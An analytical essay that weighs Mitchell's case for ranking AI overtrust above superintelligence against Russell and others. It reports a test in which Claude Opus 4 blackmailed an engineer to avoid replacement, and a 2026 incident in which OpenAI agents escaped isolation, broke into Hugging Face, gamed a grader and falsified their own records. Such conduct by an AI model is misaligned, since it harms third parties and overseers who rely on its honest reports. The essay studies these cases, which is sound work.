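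If Mitchell is right about goals and common sense, Russell's climate machine can't exist, because any machine intelligent enough to wipe out humanity would have the common sense not to try. If she is also right about human limits, there may never be a superintelligence of the kind Bostrom describes.

### Intelligence as a whole

The evidence for integration comes from people, and features can occur together in people without depending on one another. For example, everyone who can do long division has a body temperature of about 37 degrees, but a calculator can divide without being that warm.

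The history of computer chess, which Mitchell recounts herself, should make her cautious here. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 18 years later but could only play chess, and Hofstadter admitted to the Google engineers that he had been "dead wrong". Mitchell can answer, using a line from her book, that chess is only one narrow skill and that "a pile of narrow intelligences will never add up to a general intelligence".

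Her later work raises a harder problem. In The Yale Review she describes systems that do advanced mathematics but make mistakes on school problems, so skill at one task is evidently a weaker sign of skill at another in machines than in people. If she replied that such a system lacks general intelligence and so falls outside her argument, the argument would give no assurance that the system is safe. A machine could do enormous damage even if it were good at only a few things, such as breaking into computers and deceiving people, and nobody has shown that those skills require sound values.

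### Where a machine's goals come from

Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on his book, quotes Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He gives the example of a self-driving car, which accepts any address as its destination. Making it a better driver won't make it refuse addresses divisible by 17. He adds that the same is true of programs that learn from rewards, because the algorithm works the same way whatever the programmer decides to reward.

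The car shows that a narrow skill doesn't determine its own purpose, which is only weak evidence about general intelligence. Bostrom's thesis is also about what is possible in principle, whereas Mitchell is partly predicting what would happen in practice. If the only workable way to produce general intelligence is to raise a machine among people, a genius devoted to making paper clips might be possible in principle but never built. But Mitchell also writes that general intelligence "cannot exist" without values. This contradicts Bostrom outright, and she offers no evidence for it beyond the human case.

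Mitchell was right that people would not simply type a final goal into a machine. A chatbot's tendencies come from its whole training on human writing and human judgements, so in a loose sense it does grow up in human culture.

This is hardly a reason to relax, though. Tendencies that develop during training may be bad, just as some people who grow up in human society become swindlers or tyrants. Such tendencies may also go unnoticed, whereas an engineer can at least read a written objective and look for mistakes in it.

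Russell would probably agree with much of this. He thinks people can't specify an objective completely and correctly, and he wants researchers to stop designing machines around a fixed one. Both find the inserted goal unsatisfactory, but Russell concludes that AI needs new foundations, while Mitchell concludes that the scenario is unrealistic.

### Knowing what people want

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made an objection to Bostrom that is close to Mitchell's. He argued that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing people. Russell replies that the machine may understand these problems perfectly well, but that they are "none of its concern" if avoiding them is not part of its objective.

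Russell's reply also works against Mitchell, because she treats common sense and values as inseparable. A swindler has plenty of common sense. He knows that a lonely widow wants company and security, and he uses this to take her savings. He would stop if he cared about her, but knowing what she wants doesn't make him care.

Mitchell's argument is much stronger against a machine that destroys the world through a misunderstanding. A superintelligence would hardly understand a request less well than a chatbot does in 2026. If a user asks such a chatbot how to cut carbon dioxide, it will suggest forests and clean power, and it can easily explain why killing everybody is not what the user meant.

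But a machine can also use its knowledge of people against them. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company and often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to stop him from replacing it. The threat required the common sense to know what a married man would want to hide. The scenario was contrived and left the model few other ways to stay in service, so it is poor evidence of how chatbots behave in ordinary use. But it does show that a machine may understand what a person wants and still act against it.

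### Human limits and fast addition

Mitchell is least certain about the role of human limits in intelligence. She suggests that our intelligence evolved largely to let us function as a social group, and that emotions and "irrational" biases may be what make us generally intelligent rather than narrow savants. "I can't prove it," she writes, but she believes that general intelligence can't be separated from these apparent shortcomings, in people or in machines.

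Some of this is plausible. Anyone who acts before knowing all the facts must use rules of thumb, and a rule that usually works will sometimes look like a bias. A machine would have the same problem, but it might use better rules. Other human limits have no obvious connection to intelligence. People need sleep and can't copy what they know into another head, whereas engineers can copy a trained network onto a thousand computers and run it all night.

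A machine could also surpass us while still having weaknesses. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans do, yet they survive only because we allow it.

One of Mitchell's arguments about limits comes from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered, "Perhaps not." Your neurons perform a huge number of operations every second, but you can't use them directly to add up your grocery bill. You have to do it slowly, by thinking about numbers. Hofstadter distinguished the hardware from the "symbol level", where a person's thoughts are, and argued that the symbol level has no access to the calculations beneath it.

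Mitchell adds that people benefit from this barrier, because a mind with access to all its own neural activity would be overwhelmed. A thinking computer would presumably contain circuits for fast arithmetic, but it could not consciously use them, just as we cannot consciously use our neurons. If so, a superintelligence could not simply combine human flexibility with a computer's precision.

Language models support Hofstadter's view surprisingly well. GPT-3 performed about 175 billion multiplications, one for each of its weights, to produce each word or piece of a word. Yet it often gave the wrong answer when someone asked it to multiply two two-digit numbers. Its hardware multiplied correctly, but the model could not apply this ability to the user's problem.

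Engineers got round the problem by giving later models a calculator. The model writes out the sum, or a short program, as text. Ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text the model is reading. The model still has no direct access to the circuits it runs on, but no longer needs it. People use calculators too, but they take several seconds to type in one sum, while a model can quickly write a program that does a million.

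A model can use a calculator to add fast, and other programs to search records or copy documents exactly. A defender of Mitchell might object that the model and the calculator are two systems, and that only the calculator adds fast. That is true, but it doesn't address worries about what the two can do together. So Hofstadter may be right about how minds work even if Mitchell is wrong about what follows for superintelligence.

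### From doubt to policy

At the end of the op-ed, Mitchell writes that without more insight into intelligence, speculation about aligning superintelligent machines will remain science fiction and "cannot serve as a basis" for policy. This conclusion is much stronger than her argument allows. She admits she can't prove a central part of the argument, and a government may reasonably spend money to guard against a danger that probably won't materialize.

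Russell imagines that astronomers detect a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody knows how long a solution would take. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, since nobody can calculate whether or when superintelligence will arrive the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. Mitchell also has a point that it is hard to make a machine safe before anyone knows what it will be like. But that difficulty is a reason to study the problem, and governments can fund research as well as make rules.

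### A reassuring book

Reviewers took Mitchell's book as good news about AI. Her web page for the book quotes The New Yorker, which called her view "a reassuring one", and Publishers Weekly, which thought the book should "assuage lay readers' fears about AI". The psychologist Alison Gopnik welcomed it as a corrective to exaggerated fears and hopes, and the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga promised that readers would "breathe more easily". Authors quote praise on their own pages, but Mitchell could have found praise for something other than reassurance.

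The book's ranking offers reassurance only about the next few years. Mitchell's doubt that a superintelligence without human limits is possible would, if correct, be permanently reassuring, but she says she can't prove it. Together, her claims mean that the danger is probably not close and may never come, but they don't guarantee either. She also didn't mean to reassure anyone about the unreliable machines already in use.

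### From ChatGPT to the summer of 2026

In December 2022, Mitchell published an essay in Quanta Magazine on aligning AI with human values. In a passage that Mind Matters (2022) quotes, she writes that none of the projects to teach machines ethics had been particularly useful in getting them to reason about real situations. People act against their own values, values change over a lifetime, and it isn't clear whose values machines should learn. Three years earlier, she had expected a generally intelligent machine to acquire values by living in human society. The passage shows how hard acquiring them might be, and Russell could quote most of it to support his own view.

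The following June, Mitchell took part in a public debate in Toronto on whether AI research and development "poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Mitchell and Yann LeCun. The forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark before the debate.

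LeCun, Mitchell's debate partner, was optimistic for a different reason. In an interview with The Hub (2023) before the debate, he compared making AI safe to making jet engines safe, and said people would build machines to be subservient, with no desire to dominate. That plan would be hard to carry out if Mitchell was right in 2019 that nobody can easily insert goals into a generally intelligent machine. And if engineers can choose a machine's goals, as LeCun believes, some of them might choose bad ones.

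Tegmark told The Hub that AI could wipe people out in three ways. A machine might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with ours. A person might order an obedient machine to kill. Companies, armies and governments that leave their decisions to AI might also outcompete those that don't, until people are no longer in control. Mitchell's 2019 argument is mainly about the first, machines with the wrong goals. It does little to rule out the second, in which the person giving the orders has the bad goals. The third would result from giving machines too much autonomy, which she warned about in 2018, but on a far larger scale.

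A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, writing from memory, said Mitchell seemed to argue that existential risk was unlikely and that talk of it was "ungrounded speculation", because people's past fears had been overblown. If that summary is fair, this part of her case was weak, since false alarms about other technologies are little evidence about a new one.

In a July 2025 newsletter post titled "Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing", Mitchell told readers about her last column for *Science*, on why ChatGPT and Claude were "misbehaving in all kinds of ways".

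Two months later she criticized the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who had warned of an approaching superintelligence and called for the United States and China to regulate AI together. The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI* reports that he relied heavily on his friend Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. His examples included AI that had "taught itself" new languages and chatbots that pursued hidden agendas. Mitchell answered that training data explained such cases and that others had already debunked them. She also wanted regulation, but she wanted it to be based on facts and led by humans.

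Mitchell is right that a program did not mysteriously teach itself a language if its training data included that language. With bad behaviour, however, an ordinary explanation doesn't remove the danger. A chatbot might threaten someone because it has learned from thousands of thrillers how such scenes usually go. If it can send emails, it could do that person the same harm with or without a hidden agenda.

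In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an August 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, Mitchell said she "never would've dreamed" that training models on huge amounts of human language and images could bring AI to where it is now. She also said that AI systems learn and reason very differently from people, and that many researchers therefore call AI an alien kind of intelligence.

This seems to weaken her 2019 argument that any generally intelligent machine would probably share many of our limits. If machines can get this far by such different means, our emotions and biases seem less necessary for intelligence. She can still argue that a machine would need them to become generally intelligent, since she doesn't think any AI has done so yet.

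The interview also covered a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which an AI model had solved by combining two parts of mathematics in an unexpected way. Mitchell was willing to call this creative. But she wondered whether success in pure mathematics would mean that machines were "on their way to taking over everything", or whether it would be like Deep Blue's 1997 victory, which didn't necessarily lead to progress outside chess. She didn't think the average person had to fear for their job because of the result.

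Mitchell's main hope for the next five years was that researchers would learn how AI systems work by looking inside them. They could then predict what mistakes a system was likely to make and perhaps fix them. The same methods might help with goals that nobody explicitly gave the system, if researchers could detect a bad one before the system acted on it.

She was more hesitant about whether AI would take over research on AI. Her son, who is doing a doctorate in machine learning, is nervous that AI will soon do all the research in the field and improve itself, leaving no role for people. Mitchell said that she would be worried too if she were his age, but that she didn't know whether she would think the same thing. Although the discussion was about careers rather than catastrophe, a machine that improves itself is also central to the argument she attributed to Bostrom and Russell in 2019,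 and in 2026 she did not dismiss the possibility of such a machine.

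## Whether overtrust is a greater danger than superintelligence

In her op-ed for The New York Times, Mitchell ranks overtrust above superintelligence as a danger but doesn't explain what she is ranking them by. She could be making any of these claims:

- the harm claim, that overtrust does more damage now
- the priority claim, that overtrust deserves more attention now
- the dismissal claim, that superintelligence deserves little attention at all

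The harm claim can be true when the other two are false. In January 2020, seasonal flu was killing far more people than the new coronavirus, but health ministries would have been foolish to conclude that they could delay responding to the coronavirus.

### How far Mitchell's premises go

Mitchell's premises about brittleness and overtrust are enough to support the claim that overtrust has done more harm than superintelligence. People rely on AI systems that fail in ways they don't expect, and at least one person has died as a result, while superintelligence has hurt nobody because it doesn't exist. The claim would still be true if engineers were going to build a superintelligence next year. But it is weaker than her phrase "the most dangerous aspect of AI systems", which should also cover deliberate misuse. Her premises include no comparison between overtrust and, say, fraud that uses cloned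 voices.

Whether overtrust should take priority over superintelligence depends on when superintelligence might arrive, how much harm it might do, how long people would need to prepare, and how much extra work on each problem would help. Mitchell's premise that larger networks and more data won't be enough by themselves is relevant to the timing, but we can't derive a date from it, because researchers might find what's missing in three years or in eighty.

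Even a distant date for superintelligence wouldn't settle which danger is greater. In 2016 Oren Etzioni asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years. He called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had never asked whether AI was a threat. They added that, by his logic, people should ignore climate change too. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about timing, though one example is little evidence of how often this happens.

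The dismissal claim needs the most support. Its defenders have to show that superintelligence is practically impossible, that it would be harmless, or that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. Mitchell came close to this claim in her 2019 op-ed, using an argument she admitted she couldn't fully prove.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critical review of two recent predictions of catastrophe, El Louadi (2025) breaks the case for them into a chain of events that runs from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, in which the machine's goals turn out to be deadly for people. The probabilities of these steps multiply, so if each has a 10% chance, given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 0.1% chance. But the result gets close to zero only if at least one step is nearly impossible, and whether one chance in a thousand is small enough to ignore depends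 on what is at stake.

### A small chance of a very large loss

The usual reply to Mitchell's ranking is that the greater the potential harm, the lower the bar should be for taking a danger seriously. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), whose title expresses the same idea, discusses an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Invented figures show why the reply is strong. Suppose overtrust in AI kills 10,000 people a year for 30 years, or 300,000 in all, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a superintelligence kills all 8 billion people in that time. The expected loss from superintelligence is then 8 million deaths, about 27 times the loss from overtrust. Overtrust would be the larger danger only if the chance of extinction were below about 1 in 27,000.

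This calculation compares the sizes of the two dangers, but the priority claim is about where effort would do more good. Suppose $100 million spent on better checks would prevent 15,000 deaths from overtrust, 5% of the total. To save as many lives in expectation, the same money spent on superintelligence would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 2 in a million, for example from 1,000 in a million to 998. Nobody could measure whether a research programme had achieved that reduction or had raised the chance instead, even though so small a reduction sounds easy.

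Critics can also answer that nobody can estimate such probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but no superintelligence has ever existed. The available figures come from surveys of researchers' opinions. Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of the leading AI researchers in a survey by Bostrom saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity on balance, or catastrophic. In another survey, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of outcomes such as human extinction. Etzioni replied to Dafoe and Russell that scientists should assess statements about AI risk "based on data", and opinion surveys are poor data about the risk itself.

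This answer seriously weakens the calculation, because if the probability can be a guess, anyone can outrank a known danger by imagining a large enough catastrophe. But it weakens the claim that the risk can be dismissed just as much, since someone who can't estimate the chance of extinction can't say that it is below 1 in 27,000 either. It does give a modest reason to favour work whose results can be checked. A hospital can find out whether doctors catch more of a program's errors after a change in procedure, whereas research on superintelligence has few tests of that kind.

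### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Many people who make the priority claim also think that attention is limited and that fear of superintelligence leaves less of it for present harms. The British House of Lords has taken roughly this view. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The Lords also said that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks, so they accepted the priority claim but not the dismissal claim.

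Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The third and largest experiment asked for all three ratings.

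Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it didn't consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is consistent with the idea that existential risk distracts people from those harms. However, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third experiment, the difference was small, in the opposite direction and well within the range of chance. People in all its groups thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

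The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't distract people from present harms, but weaker evidence about the priority claim. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose, and so does a foundation with one grant. The experiments measured opinions just after people had read the headlines, so they can't show how years of such coverage affect budgets. And the present harms that worried people most were bias, misinformation and job losses, which overlap only partly with overtrust.

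Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organizations that campaign on AI or advise on it, report that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action. In their message tests, concern rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction draw little public attention away from present harms, though they may draw more attention away among researchers and governments.

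### The break-ins of July 2026

Mitchell's contrast between stupid and superintelligent machines leaves out systems that are skilled enough to do serious damage but don't reliably stick to what people have authorized. In July 2026, systems like these broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It started tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each carry out a computer task without a person directing every step. It meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they obtained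 some private data. Agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

Many of the agents had tasks that, unknown to OpenAI, were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the required answers. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic grader to reject answers obtained by cheating, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the grader worked. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

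METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes asked whether it was ethical, but rarely stopped as a result. One said it was continuing because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. A few agents refused to take part. METR's search found three to six that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

OpenAI and METR agreed on the questions for METR's inquiry, but OpenAI chose the dates and could remove confidential material from the report. METR took no payment and wrote that the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions. Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had AI agents do much of the reading, though they describe these agents as "often-unreliable". The finer counts may therefore be wrong, but the break-in is not in doubt, because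 Hugging Face disclosed it several days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

### Too much autonomy and too much skill

Much of this fits Mitchell's warning. OpenAI gave its agents wide autonomy and let some of them run for days without the monitoring it used on much of its other work. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also left out protections that are included in the versions it gives customers. In a later test, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems.

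Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. In early July, heavy activity by agents crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests, but the people leading the repair didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Like Uber with its test cars, OpenAI trusted the whole arrangement too much, even though it didn't fully trust the agents themselves and had tried to lock them in.

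Some of the agents' errors also look like failures of common sense. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead as if it had received permission. An employee would know that a colleague can't authorize a break-in at another company. Like Ulam's key, an authorization is defined by its role, and the agent that posted "GO" had no authority to give one.

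Other parts don't fit. Pedro Domingos's phrase "too stupid", which Mitchell quotes, hardly describes agents that found previously unknown security flaws and divided the work among hundreds of copies. Mitchell worried that people would not recognize a system's limitations, but OpenAI was at least as unprepared for its agents' abilities. The usual remedy for the kind of errors she listed in 2018 is a more capable system, but here a less capable one would have failed at the same tasks and harmed nobody.

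The agents also influenced one another, which makes an average error rate even less useful than it was for the insurer's claims program. Suppose tests of single agents had shown that one in 100 would join an attack on an outside company. If the agents acted independently, about five out of 533 would join. METR counted 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. These agents were not typical, because many had found the board while looking for ways to cheat. Even so, testing agents one at a time would have given a developer little warning.

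### What each side can claim

People who share Mitchell's view can say that the main failure was human. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to describing the agents as a civilization or a conspiracy. She argues that such language treats programs as people and distracts from OpenAI's own failures, and that the real danger is inadequate safeguards. The journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, had answered similar arguments in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026). He agrees that developers are responsible for what their models do, but adds that they still don't fully control them. These points can both be true, and both matter to someone whose servers are under attack.

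The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* (2026), took some comfort that the system had not set itself a goal and was only trying to cheat on a test. He still called the attack a wake-up call and wanted the industry to slow down or pause. He wrote soon after OpenAI's first announcement, and METR's later findings slightly weaken his reassurance, because some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, which was not part of the task OpenAI had set them.

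Those who worry most about superintelligence can say that machines got past their makers' controls and pursued an aim nobody wanted, even while writing that it was out of bounds. Russell had described this kind of machine in his reply to Rodney Brooks. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, goes much further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover.

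That figure is an impression, and there is no scale to check it against. Cotra concedes that the agents "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky". They were also far from superintelligent. They misjudged the grader, got in one another's way and spent days on an attack that could not improve their scores. Ordinary safeguards that OpenAI already had would probably have stopped them. The incident therefore makes it more believable that a capable machine may act against its developers' wishes, which is one step in the argument. It is only weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen or whether people could keep control of the resulting systems.

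Whether or not Mitchell is right about superintelligence, her side has to concede that machines without general intelligence can already do serious damage through skill. Research on keeping skilled machines within their instructions now addresses a present danger, and much of it is what people worried about superintelligence have been asking for.

The two dangers may also be less separate than the ranking implies. In the takeover that Cotra fears, AI agents keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and recruit newer models into it, while the company hands over more and more of its work to them and governments come to depend on the results. This requires overtrust, because people have to keep delegating work they no longer check properly. A company that took Mitchell's warning seriously and limited its agents' autonomy would make such a takeover much less likely.

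Checking is harder, however, when a system tampers with the evidence. An insurer's clerk looking for a program's unintended errors can at least assume that the file shows what the program did. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. These cases were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic grader, but a human reviewer would have read the same record.
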